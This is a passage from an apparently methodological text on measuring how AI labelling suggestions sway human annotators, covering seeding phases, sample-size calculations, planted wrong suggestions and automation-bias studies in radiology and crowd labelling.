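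Suppose the model in the running example repeats the labeller's answer on a quarter of pages and works normally on the rest. Its accuracy would fall from 85% to about 81%, but its agreement with the locked answers would rise from 64% to 73%. A researcher would probably misread this agreement as evidence that people and the model were reaching the same conclusions independently, because the labellers had answered before seeing the model's suggestions. Labellers would also see their own mistakes confirmed by what looked like a second opinion.

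The system should save the suggestion before the labeller opens the item, and the request that generates it should contain only the item. If the model retrains as labels arrive, the system should also record which version made each suggestion and which labels that version had learned from, because the labeller's answer to one item could affect the suggestion for a near-identical item before anyone has locked in an answer to it.

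### When first answers are not fully unaided

Even if the order is right and the model has not seen the answer, the locked answer may not be what the labeller would have given in a project without suggestions. For example, labellers who know a suggestion is coming may put less effort into the first answer and save their attention for the second.

If labellers are careless with their first answers, the suggestions will look more useful than they are. Suppose labellers who would normally be right on 70% of pages put in less effort and get only 65% right at first, but still reach 77.5% after seeing the suggestions. The suggestions would appear to add 12.5 points of accuracy, when the real gain over careful unaided work was 7.5 points.

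In the trial of clinicians, knowing that AI help was coming does not seem to have made them careless with their first answers. Those answers scored 75%, while physicians with only conventional resources had scored 74% in an earlier study of the same cases. Crowd workers paid by the item might take less care, since they have more to gain from rushing.

A project can discourage rushing by paying for accurate first answers. It can also make the first answer final on a random share of items, without telling labellers in advance which ones. Labellers would then have a reason to take care with every first answer.

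#### Influence carried over from earlier items

A labeller who answers a page unaided may already have seen hundreds of suggestions on other pages. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after it stops giving advice. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI was right on most samples but always wrong on those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

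In an experiment with 199 people, half worked with the AI and half without it, and then everyone worked without it. In the last phase, people who had used the AI misclassified 18% of the samples of that type, compared with 5% for the others. The effect also appeared with new samples that had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and so had no right answer. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 out of five in the direction of its mistake, compared with 2.2 for the others.

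A further experiment with 197 people varied whether they worked with the AI first or without it first. Those who began with the AI misclassified 37% of the samples it got wrong, and 33% after it was switched off. Those who began without it misclassified 7%, then 37% once it started giving advice. Successful practice without the AI had not protected them, so opening a project with a seeding phase may not protect labellers either. About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing a model's mistakes does not necessarily stop people from following it.

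An answer-first design could easily miss this kind of learning. A labeller who has seen the model label ten magazine reviews as "book review" may enter the same label as the locked answer to the eleventh. Their agreement with the model would then look independent, because they answered before seeing its suggestion.

The size of this effect probably varies. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did not move towards predictions they had seen at least two weeks earlier, whereas Vicente and Matute tested people immediately after they had used the AI. An answer-first design is closer to Vicente and Matute's study, because the next page usually follows within seconds.

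Warnings may help. In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute told some participants that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. After the AI was switched off, these participants misclassified about 14% of the samples it had got wrong, compared with about 28% for those who were not warned. In another experiment in the paper, people who used the AI after a warning still made more mistakes than people who worked without the AI.

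This result is more encouraging than that of Akter and colleagues' school-plan study, in which a warning barely changed analysts' agreement with the model. The tasks may explain the difference. People who doubted the AI could look at the sample again to see which colour was more common, but an analyst who doubts a suggested topic has no equally simple check.

A project can look for carry-over by putting the items in random order and comparing people's first answers on early items with those on later items. If the model stays fixed and people's first answers increasingly match its suggestions, they may be learning to label as it does. They may also be getting better at the task, so the project needs a comparison group that labels the same items and never sees a suggestion.

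The labelling tool could also collect every first answer in a batch before revealing any suggestions, so that no suggestion from that batch could affect those answers. This would take longer, because labellers would have to reopen pages they had partly forgotten. Their first answers in the next batch could still be influenced, because by then they would have seen the model's answers to the previous one.

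## Starting with a phase without suggestions

In a seeding phase, people label an opening batch of items before the system shows any suggestions. Labellers can carry habits from one suggestion over to later items, so this phase may be the only time in a project when their labels are free of the model's influence.

Seed labels train the first model, which often has no other training data, and record how people label before seeing its output. A phase long enough for training can be too short to give a useful record. Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, simulated a project in which experts' labels arrived gradually. Their model improved rapidly over the first 70 texts, then more slowly, so they suggest that similar projects could start showing suggestions at about that point. But if a labeller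 in the running example matches the model on 64% of pages, an estimate of that rate from 70 pages has a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

### Choosing the seed items

To serve as a baseline, seed items should be a random sample of the items people will label later. If the project starts with easy items, labellers will agree with the model unusually often at first, which can hide a later rise in agreement caused by suggestions. Starting with items chosen by active learning tends to have the opposite effect, because it usually picks hard ones.

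Simard and colleagues warn that finding the first examples by search, as users of their book-review system do, can leave gaps. Someone collecting recipes, for example, may not think to search for every cuisine. They also explain that random sampling is impractical for rare categories. If one web page in 10,000 is a book review, a person would have to label about ten million random pages to find 1,000 reviews. A project labelling a rare category can train its first model on pages found by search and label a separate random sample as a baseline. It could draw part of that sample from the search results and part from all other pages, and report agreement separately for each part, because the many pages that are obviously not book reviews would dominate a combined figure.

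For their German Covid-19 study, Beck and colleagues drew 200 seed tweets at random from about 238,000, and four experts labelled them. These labels could be used to train the model, but they gave no baseline for the students who worked with suggestions, because those students saw suggestions from their first tweet.

### How many seed items a baseline needs

The number of items needed for a margin of error *d* is approximately:

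n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the agreement rate the project expects. If the project has no estimate, setting p to 0.5 gives the largest and therefore safest number. In the running example, unaided labellers match 64% of all suggestions and 30% of wrong ones.

| Margin of error wanted | Seed items for overall agreement | Seed items for agreement with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 40 | 240 |
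| 10 points | 89 | 540 |
| 5 points | 354 | 2,150 |

The numbers in the last column are much larger because only 15% of the suggestions are wrong. A project that needs only an average across labellers can divide the items among them, but it should add some extra items because labels from the same person tend to be alike. For example, 20 people labelling 18 pages each would give a margin of error of about 5 points for the group, but about 22 points for any one person.

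These numbers include only seed labels that the model has not trained on. A model can reproduce many of the labels it learned from, so its agreement with them is weak evidence of how often it would agree with the same person on new items. The project can keep some seed labels out of training. If it needs all of them for training, it can split the seed items into five parts, train a model on four, compare that model's suggestions with the labels in the fifth, and repeat this for each part.

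### Why agreement can rise without influence

The simplest analysis compares agreement with the model during and after the seeding phase. However, it counts the effects of any other changes over the same period, including changes in the model itself, as effects of the suggestions.

Suppose the labellers in the running example ignore every suggestion, so r is 0, and are still right on 70% of pages. The first model, trained on only a few seed labels, is right on 60%, and a later model is right on 85%.

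Agreement with the first model = 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 54%

Agreement with the later model = 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64%

Agreement rises by 10 points although the labellers have not changed. The rise is larger when the labellers are more accurate. For the specialists who are right on 95.7% of pages, agreement would go from 59% to 82%. That 23-point rise exceeds the 18 points that suggestions add in the crowd project.

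Using the same version of the model for both periods fixes this problem. The later model would also match 64% of the seed labels kept out of training, so the apparent rise would disappear.

Comparing agreement with the seeding phase doesn't correct for changes in the labellers. If practice raises their unaided accuracy from 65% to 70%, their unaided agreement with the later model rises from 60.5% to 64%. If they also adopt half of the suggestions, agreement reaches 82%, and the comparison overestimates the influence of the suggestions as 21.5 points instead of 18. People can also get worse as they tire or lose interest. Among the German students who never saw suggestions, accuracy on the test tweets fell from 74% in the first round to 68% in the second, though with only seven students this may have been chance.

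The items may change too, especially if the system switches from random seed items to active learning. Suppose the later model is right on 60% of the pages it selects. Labellers who adopt half of its suggestions agree with it on 77% of those pages, which is 13 points more than on the random seed pages. But they would have agreed with it on 54% of the selected pages unaided, so the suggestions raised agreement by 23 points.

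### Changing categories during labelling

People often revise their idea of a category as they see more examples. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this concept evolution and points out that it makes labels inconsistent. The paper reports five experiments on it, including a controlled lab study. Tools that helped people define and refine a category as they worked led to more consistent labels than ordinary labelling did.

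Sometimes the model's output prompts the revision. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners graded the output of a language model that had extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's output. Two, for example, first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

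One participant twice gave a bad grade to output they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A person's labels can therefore stay the same after their opinion has changed. According to the paper, criteria probably would not settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the model's output, but the sessions were too short to test this.

A labeller may redefine "book review" because of the items themselves or to accommodate the model's suggestions. The model has influenced them only in the second case, even though no single suggestion made the difference. Agreement with the model could rise by the same amount in both cases.

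Revisions also complicate the use of seed labels. Simard and colleagues' system lets users edit old labels when their understanding of a category changes, which should help the next model. But if an edit overwrites the original label, the project loses its record of how the person labelled the item before seeing suggestions. The tool should keep the original and store each revision with its date.

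### The housing-comment study

*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) compared the same annotators before and after they saw suggestions. The annotators labelled social media comments about the housing market for the commenter's level of concern, the factors affecting affordability, and what the commenter thought was making things better or worse. They worked alone in the first round and corrected labels from a large language model (LLM) in the second.

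Agreement was much higher in the second round. The annotators also used the labels in different proportions and combined them differently. The LLM's labels did not shift in a similar way, which makes it less likely that the comments had changed, since a different mix would probably have changed the LLM's labels too.

Francis and colleagues conclude that LLM suggestions erode human subjectivity and make annotators' labels converge. This is plausible, particularly because Schroeder and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared separate groups of crowd workers. But the annotators had more experience by the second round and may have developed a clearer or more widely shared idea of the categories. The stability of the LLM's labels does not rule this out. A group that worked alone in both rounds would have shown how much agreement rose without suggestions.

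### Adding people who never see suggestions

In a study by Schulz and colleagues, experts in medicine or school teaching marked steps in students' diagnostic reasoning, such as forming a hypothesis or evaluating evidence. All the experts first worked without suggestions, and the researchers trained a model on the agreed labels. Three of the five medical experts and two of the four teaching experts then saw the model's suggestions and were told to accept only those that matched what they would have marked anyway. The other two experts in each field continued without suggestions.

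The table shows the experts' average agreement with the model, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Phase | Medicine, suggestions group | Medicine, unaided group | Teaching, suggestions group | Teaching, unaided group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening phase, nobody sees suggestions | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| First phase with suggestions | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Later phase with suggestions | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
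| Later phase, suggestions withdrawn | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

When suggestions first appeared, agreement with the model fell slightly among the experts who saw them and much further among the unaided experts. Agreement probably fell because the model had trained on the texts from the opening phase, so it matched those labels better than labels on new texts. The opening phase was therefore too high a baseline, and looking only at the experts with suggestions would hide the suggestions' influence. Comparing the groups within the same phase reveals it, with gaps of 0.08 and 0.10 in the two fields at first and 0.14 in both later.

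When the researchers withdrew the suggestions, the gap almost disappeared in teaching but remained at 0.07 in medicine. The medical experts may have kept some labelling habits they picked up from the model, but each group had only two or three people, so individual differences could also explain a gap of that size.

Schulz and colleagues consider the bias negligible, partly because experts with suggestions agreed with unaided experts about as well as the unaided experts agreed with one another. This is reassuring about the quality of the labels, but a project that used the experts' agreement with the model's suggestions as independent evidence of the model's accuracy would still have overestimated that accuracy.

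### When the model has learned from the labeller

A model trained on a person's seed labels can agree with that person without influencing them. Suppose a labeller is wrong on 30% of pages. Half of these mistakes are random slips, and the other half come from a consistent habit, such as counting magazine reviews as book reviews. If the model learns the habit but not the slips, it is right on 85% of pages, as in the running example, and the labeller shares all its mistakes.

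The labeller and the model are both right on 70% of pages and both wrong on 15%, so they agree on 85% even if the labeller ignores every suggestion, although only 70% of the labels are then right. If the model were equally accurate but its mistakes were independent of the labeller's, adopting half of its suggestions would produce only 82% agreement.

Keeping some seed labels out of training prevents the project from mistaking this agreement for influence, because the model would also match 85% of those labels. The agreement remains, since the held-out labels reflect the same habit.

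The project can measure the effect of the habit by comparing the person's unaided labels with those of two equally accurate models, one trained on that person's labels and the other on someone else's. In this example, the labeller would agree with their own model on 85% of pages and with the other on 64%. The real difference may be smaller if the two people learned the same habits from the same instructions.

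Schulz and colleagues also trained a personal model for each expert in the suggestions groups, using only that expert's labels from the opening phases. Four of the five models scored 1 to 6 F1 points higher against their own expert's labels than against the agreed labels, so they had probably learned something of the expert's style. But in a later phase without suggestions, the experts agreed with their own models about as much as the unaided group did (0.41 versus 0.45 in medicine, and 0.34 versus 0.32 in teaching).

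In the German study, the personal models did not consistently raise acceptance. One student accepted fewer suggestions as their model adapted to them. Another student, whose model had changed relatively little, accepted the most suggestions in the second round.

Both studies suggest the effect was small, but neither gave the personal and shared models equal amounts of training data. A fairer test would be to train one model for each of two people on the same number of labels, then show each person suggestions from both models in random order.

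### Checks that continue after the seeding phase

A project can repeat some seed items later without suggestions, to see whether people label them differently. But people change some answers even when no model is involved. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label 50 items for each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. On average, their answers matched 74.2% of the time. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so changes would probably be less common on ordinary items. They also cite two studies in which people became less consistent as the gap between sessions grew.

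The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their number. Suppose a labeller repeats 200 seed pages and changes 50 answers. If the labeller is only being inconsistent, about 25 changes should move towards the current model's suggestions and 25 away from them. If 40 move towards the suggestions and 10 away, agreement with the model has risen by 15 percentage points.

The project should choose the repeated pages at random. If it repeated only the 72 pages on which the labeller had disagreed with the model, about 25 of those answers would move towards the model just because the labeller is inconsistent, and that shift could look like strong influence.

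Schulz and colleagues tested part of this method by repeating 50 texts without telling the experts. The experts' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.77 in medicine and 0.71 in teaching. It was similar with and without suggestions. But the groups given suggestions could also see them on the repeated texts, so the study did not test whether their unaided labelling had changed.

Hiding the model's suggestions on randomly chosen items can continue the record of unaided labels after the seeding phase ends. Researchers have tested random hiding in several settings, but combining it with a seeding phase is mainly a proposal. The combination would be useful because people's attitudes to a model can change as they work with it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan had 153 people review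 a simulated face detector's output over three rounds. People who corrected the detector's mistakes trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who only marked its output right or wrong, whether or not the detector improved. The study did not measure influence on labels, but its results suggest that influence measured just after seeding might change later.

Researchers can also vary the length of the seeding phase at random. Suppose 40 labellers are split at random into four groups, which start seeing suggestions after 100, 200, 300 and 400 pages. On pages 201 to 300, two groups see suggestions and two do not, although all four have had the same amount of practice. If everyone labels the same pages and all the suggestions come from the same model, the difference between the groups with and without suggestions shows the effect of working with them. Neither Schulz and colleagues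 nor Francis and colleagues staggered the start this way, and the case for doing so in labelling is still mostly theoretical.

If a trained model already exists, the project can instead have half the people start with suggestions and half without, then switch. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* describes a pilot on video labelling that balanced the order of conditions. Balancing the order evens out the effect of practice, but not the carry-over from suggestions to later unaided work.

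### Steering a model without seed labels

People who use LLMs to label data often skip the seeding phase. They write instructions, look at the labels the LLM produces, and revise the instructions until they are satisfied. He, Naphade and Huang (2025), in *Prompting in the Dark*, studied 20 people who did this to sort tweets about Covid-19 into five levels of sentiment, from extremely negative to extremely positive. Everyone revised their instructions at least four times, then labelled 50 other tweets by hand. The researchers used these labels to score each version of the instructions.

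After four revisions, average accuracy had risen only from 54.2% to 55.3%. Accuracy improved for nine people, fell for ten and stayed the same for one. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a single tweet changes a person's score by 2 points. The results give little reason to think that people reliably bring an LLM closer to their own judgement by revising instructions in this way.

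The LLM may also have changed their judgement. Eight people saw its explanations for its labels, and the labels they later gave by hand were more alike than those of the other 12, with an average kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.19. He et al. suggest that the explanations encouraged people to align with the LLM. The groups were not fully random, because the other 12 included two people who could have seen explanations but turned them off.

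People produced the reference labels after working with the LLM. If its output had already changed their idea of "extremely negative", the accuracy scores would overstate how well the instructions captured their original view. Labels made at the start would avoid this problem, but might no longer reflect what they wanted by the end.

He and colleagues propose that people first label 50 to 100 items by hand. The system would then hide these labels, even from the person who made them, and show only signals such as the LLM's accuracy. This would give people some guidance without tying them too closely to their first decisions. The system could also invite them to relabel the items from time to time.

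The researchers have not tested this proposal, and it relies on a small number of labels. At 55% accuracy, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 labels and 10 with 100. Comparing two versions of the instructions on the same items would usually be more precise, but people who kept revising to raise the score could end up with instructions that suited those items better than the rest of the data. If people relabel the items, the project should keep both sets of labels, using the originals to see how their judgement has changed and the new ones to check whether the LLM follows their current definition.

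## Planting wrong suggestions

A project can plant wrong suggestions to learn sooner how its labellers respond to them. A model that is right on 85% of pages makes few mistakes, so waiting for enough of them to occur naturally may take a long time.

The project collects items with trusted reference labels, made by people who did not see the model's suggestions. For each of these test items, the system randomly suggests either the right label or a wrong one. It then mixes the test items into the ordinary work, where labellers can't tell them apart.

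Beck and colleagues calculate undercorrection as the share of wrong suggestions that labellers accept, and overcorrection as the share of right suggestions that they reject. A project needs both rates, because someone who rejects every suggestion has no undercorrection. In the running example, labellers who adopt half of the suggestions undercorrect on 65% of wrong suggestions and overcorrect on 15% of right ones.

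### Estimating the adoption rate

With two labels, these rates are enough to estimate how often labellers adopt suggestions. As in the agreement formula, r is the adoption rate and h is unaided accuracy. A labeller who doesn't adopt a wrong suggestion still matches it if their own answer is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − h. So:

Agreement on right suggestions = r + (1 − r)h

Agreement on wrong suggestions = r + (1 − r)(1 − h)

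Adding the two gives 1 + r, and therefore:

r = (agreement on right suggestions) + (agreement on wrong suggestions) − 1

In the example, r is 0.85 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.5. The first equation then gives an unaided accuracy of (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.70. Neither figure requires anyone to label a page unaided.

The estimate of unaided accuracy is less dependable than r, because it assumes that labellers adopt right and wrong suggestions equally often. Suppose labellers who are right on 70% of pages unaided can partly tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and match 88% of the right ones and 48% of the wrong ones. The formulas give an r of 0.36 and an unaided accuracy of 81%, which is 11 points too high. The r is still meaningful, because it is the difference between these labellers' accuracy with a right suggestion (88%) and with a wrong one (52%). Hiding the suggestion on some items would reveal the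 error in the estimate of unaided accuracy.

With more than two labels, people can reject a wrong suggestion and choose a different wrong label, so the sum of the agreement rates gives too low a value for r. The difference in accuracy between items with right and wrong suggestions still equals r if people either adopt a suggestion or ignore it.

### Why a model's own mistakes mislead

The mistakes a model has already made tend to fall on hard pages, where people also go wrong, so applying the formula to them doesn't replace planting wrong suggestions.

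Suppose nobody is influenced, and people are right on 75% of the pages the model gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is still about 70%. They match 75% of the right suggestions and 60% of the wrong ones, so the formula gives an r of 0.35 when the true value is 0.

The table shows what the same uninfluenced labellers would produce under other arrangements.

| How the project sets the suggestions | Agreement on right suggestions | Agreement on wrong suggestions | Estimated r |
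|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's own suggestions | 75% | 60% | 0.35 |
| Plants wrong labels on random pages, but compares them with the model's own right suggestions | 75% | 30% | 0.05 |
| Chooses a right or wrong label at random for every test page | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| Does the same, but only on pages the model gets wrong | 40% | 60% | 0 |

A small error remains in the second row because the pages the model gets right are easier than average. The last row describes a compromise. The project takes pages the model got wrong, shows its actual suggestion to a random half of the labellers, and shows the right label to the others. The mistakes are realistic, and difficulty can't distort the comparison because both groups see the same pages.

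Even without seeing a model's suggestion, people make the same mistake often enough to matter. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised study in which an AI suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but only some physicians saw them. When the AI was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where its suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant, and most of the matching errors made with the suggestion visible would probably have occurred anyway.

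### Wrong suggestions to radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in breast images. They saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right on the first ten mammograms and deliberately wrong on 12 of the other 40.

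| Readers | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

If the 12 mammograms were no harder than the others, and readers either adopted a suggestion or ignored it, the differences imply adoption rates of about 0.60, 0.57 and 0.37, and unaided accuracy of about 49%, 57% and 72%. If the 12 were harder, the true adoption rates would be lower. These figures can't be checked within the experiment because, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare the results with readings made without AI.

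Experience seems to have helped, but the estimate for the most experienced readers is based on five people, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study. The direction of the error also mattered, as inexperienced readers followed suggestions that were too high on the scale significantly more than either other group did.

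Sánchez cautions against applying these percentages to clinics. An error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is convincing evidence that specialists can follow wrong suggestions, but it gives little idea of how often they do so at work.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used real errors instead. They picked ten brain scans on which commercial software had marked at least one aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there, and ten on which all its marks were right. Nine radiologists, who did not know how the set had been put together, read every scan once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart.

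The radiologists also read the same scans without the software, which gave the researchers the baseline that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. The radiologists had some doubt about the falsely marked places, rating them as anything other than "certainly not present", in 34 of 90 readings without the software and 50 of 90 with it. Only the increase of 16 is evidence of influence. With assisted readings alone, the researchers might have attributed all 50 to the software.

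Nearly all of the increase came from less experienced readers. Without the software, the three residents were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm. With it, they were certain in only 7. The number fell from 18 to 14 for the three board-certified radiologists, which could be chance, and stayed at 19 for the three neuroradiologists. Expertise seems to have protected readers more here than in the mammography results, perhaps because a specialist can examine a marked vessel and recognise a harmless loop. But each group had only three people, so the difference between the studies may be chance.

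The software also helped the residents, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A test that counted only responses to false marks would not have measured this benefit.

Two radiologists told the researchers that they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Labellers may likewise accept a suggestion they don't believe to avoid having to justify rejecting it to a supervisor. A high undercorrection rate could result from either this reluctance or carelessness.

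Every scan in the aneurysm study carried at least one mark, so the study did not test how people respond when software overlooks something. Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study that tested this with ten breast-screening readers. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A project that asks people to find things in images should therefore remove some correct marks as well as add false ones.

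### How plausible to make the errors

Planted errors can be easier to spot than the model's own. For example, almost anyone would reject the suggestion "book review" for a web page that lists a plumber's prices. A project that planted only errors like that would underestimate how many of the model's real mistakes its labellers accept.

Beck and colleagues' carbon dioxide experiment shows how large the difference can be. The researchers modelled the planted errors on mistakes that a language model had made on similar company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors in which the figure itself was wrong, for example because of swapped digits, and about 77% of those in which the figure was in the table but belonged to a different year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the project's rules about which figures counted.

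Suppose a project plants only swapped digits, but these make up just a fifth of its model's real mistakes and the rest break the rules. The project would estimate that labellers catch 82% of the model's mistakes, when they actually catch about 41%.

The same lack of understanding can make people reject correct suggestions. In one table, the suggested figure was correct, but participants had to know about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to recognise this. Only 21% of them handled it correctly.

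These figures alone do not measure influence because, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment had no group that extracted the numbers without suggestions. People who accepted a number that broke the rules might have picked the same number themselves.

Making an error obvious doesn't guarantee that people will fix it either. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that someone had supposedly marked 5 out of 10, beside a list showing which of the five answers were right. The correct mark was 8 for teachers shown four right answers and 2 for those shown one. The researchers used a panel that included three educators to make the exercises realistic, and compared the errors with mistakes ChatGPT made when grading.

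When the student deserved an 8, teachers' own marks were off by about 1.4 points on average if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and by about 1.6 if they thought an AI had. A regression estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the student deserved a 2, the supposed source made no clear difference.

The experiment compares two sources of a wrong mark, so it can't measure the total effect of seeing one. It suggests that a project should plant errors in both directions and report the results for each separately. In the running example, labellers might readily correct a false "book review" but overlook a false "not a book review". But Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between false positives and false negatives in two experiments with simulated tissue samples, so how much direction matters probably depends on the task.

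### Early impressions, effort and attitudes

Planted errors could change how labellers treat later suggestions, particularly if the errors come early. Vicente and Matute cite two studies in which people who saw an AI fail from the start followed it less afterwards, so they kept wrong suggestions out of their own first ten trials.

Beck and colleagues tested the idea directly with 2,784 participants. Half saw three wrong suggestions at the start and half saw three right ones, for the same three tables. Everyone then checked the same seven suggestions, four of which were wrong. The groups did not differ meaningfully in undercorrection or overcorrection on those seven.

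This makes an unlucky start less likely to spoil a test, but the experiment was short and the AI was unusually bad. Even people who began with three right suggestions soon met several errors, which may have erased any early impression. The result may not hold for a labeller who sees hundreds of right suggestions before the first mistake. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its last five wrong suggestions more often than its first five. Planting errors at random throughout the work protects against both effects and lets the project check whether undercorrection rises over time.

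Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants an extra £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but this didn't improve accuracy either. The bonus may have been too small or seemed too hard to win. Participants may also have been trying already but lacked the knowledge they needed to spot broken rules.

Beck and colleagues found that people accept more wrong suggestions when they must correct each error they flag. This finding is harder to interpret. The paper's abstract emphasises the harm, but people who had to make corrections also rejected fewer right suggestions. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), and a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics showed no difference in accuracy.

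The effect of such a change on accuracy depends on the share of suggestions that are wrong. If the extra step made people 5 percentage points more likely to accept any suggestion, right or wrong, accuracy would fall by about 0.7 points on Beck and colleagues' seven tables, where most suggestions were wrong. With a model that is right 85% of the time, accuracy would rise by 3.5 points. A project should therefore not use accuracy on planted items to estimate the accuracy of its ordinary labels unless both have the same share of wrong suggestions.

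Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. People who viewed AI and automation favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Scepticism improved accuracy because so many of the suggestions were wrong, and it might not do so with a better model.

The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so something else about the sceptics could explain their results. Only 1,230 participants took the attitude survey, a week before the task. Those who did not take it performed much like the people who favoured AI, so a project that recruits crowd workers in the usual way may get labellers who tend to accept wrong suggestions.

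### How many errors to plant

Planting too many errors makes the model look worse than it is. If a project in the running example showed a wrong label on a random 10% of pages, the accuracy labellers saw would drop from 85% to 76.5%. People can notice such changes. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, participants who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22% on average, when it was 17%. If labellers become more careful as a result, undercorrection will look rarer than it is in normal work.

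The project can avoid this by giving the test pages the same error rate as the model. Of 1,000 test pages, 150 chosen at random would carry a wrong suggestion and the other 850 a right one. The estimate of r would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Splitting the pages equally between wrong and right suggestions would reduce the margin to about 5 points, but labellers would see the model fail on half of the test pages.

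Collecting 1,000 trusted labels is expensive. It is cheaper to have 20 labellers judge the same 50 test pages, with the system choosing separately for each person which suggestions to make wrong. This also produces 1,000 judgements, and it allows a comparison of responses to right and wrong suggestions on the same page. However, the result depends heavily on those 50 pages, so the true margin of error is wider than the simple formula gives.

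Neither plan would measure individual labellers precisely. Each labeller would see only seven or eight wrong suggestions, so the margin of error for one person's undercorrection rate would be more than 30 percentage points. It would be unfair to dismiss someone for missing five of them.

### What to tell labellers

Telling people about planted errors may change the behaviour the project wants to measure. Vicente and Matute gave 175 students different descriptions of the same simulated AI, then counted how often they misclassified the samples on which it was wrong. The error rate was 29% among students told nothing about its accuracy, 20% among those told that 80% of its recommendations were correct, and 13% among those told that 20% were wrong. The last two descriptions mean the same thing, so the wording may matter as well as the information. But the only statistically clear difference was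 between the first and last groups, on the second half of the wrong suggestions.

A notice that some suggestions are deliberately wrong would probably have a similar effect. Suppose it lowered the adoption rate in the running example from 0.5 to 0.3. Labellers would accept fewer wrong suggestions, but they would also reject more correct ones, so the accuracy of their ordinary labels would fall from 77.5% to 74.5%. Vicente and Matute's students, however, did equally well on the other samples whatever they had read, though most of those samples were very easy.

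Complete secrecy about planted errors is hard to justify when people's pay or reputation depends on their work. A reasonable compromise is to tell all labellers at the start that the project includes quality checks, without describing them, and to explain the errors afterwards. The notice should be the same during the test and the ordinary work. If labellers read it only before a special test session, the result won't apply to the rest of the project.

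Training is unlikely to make planted errors harmless. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received a language model's normal advice on six written cases, and the other half received advice with serious errors planted in it for three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

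### Keeping planted labels out of the data

Planted errors can end up in the dataset. If a project plants 150 wrong suggestions and labellers accept 65% of them, the dataset gains about 98 wrong labels. The system should mark every test item before anyone opens it, and store the planted suggestion separately from the model's real suggestion. In the final dataset, the trusted reference label should replace the labeller's answer on each test item.

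The project should also exclude right answers on test items from any estimate of ordinary accuracy, since it chose those suggestions itself. If the model retrains during the work, the system must immediately block labels on test items from the training data, because by the time someone cleans the data at the end, the model may already have learned from a planted error and repeated it on similar pages.

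Labellers can also learn planted errors. In Vicente and Matute's study, the mistake that participants picked up from the AI always involved the same kind of sample. If a project planted "not a book review" on every magazine review, its labellers could learn that rule and apply it to ordinary pages. Spreading the errors over different kinds of page and telling labellers the correct answers after the test both reduce this risk.

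In medicine, researchers should plant errors only in archived cases that play no part in a patient's care. Correcting the dataset later would not help a patient whose doctor had already acted on a false result.

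## Estimating influence from ordinary usage records

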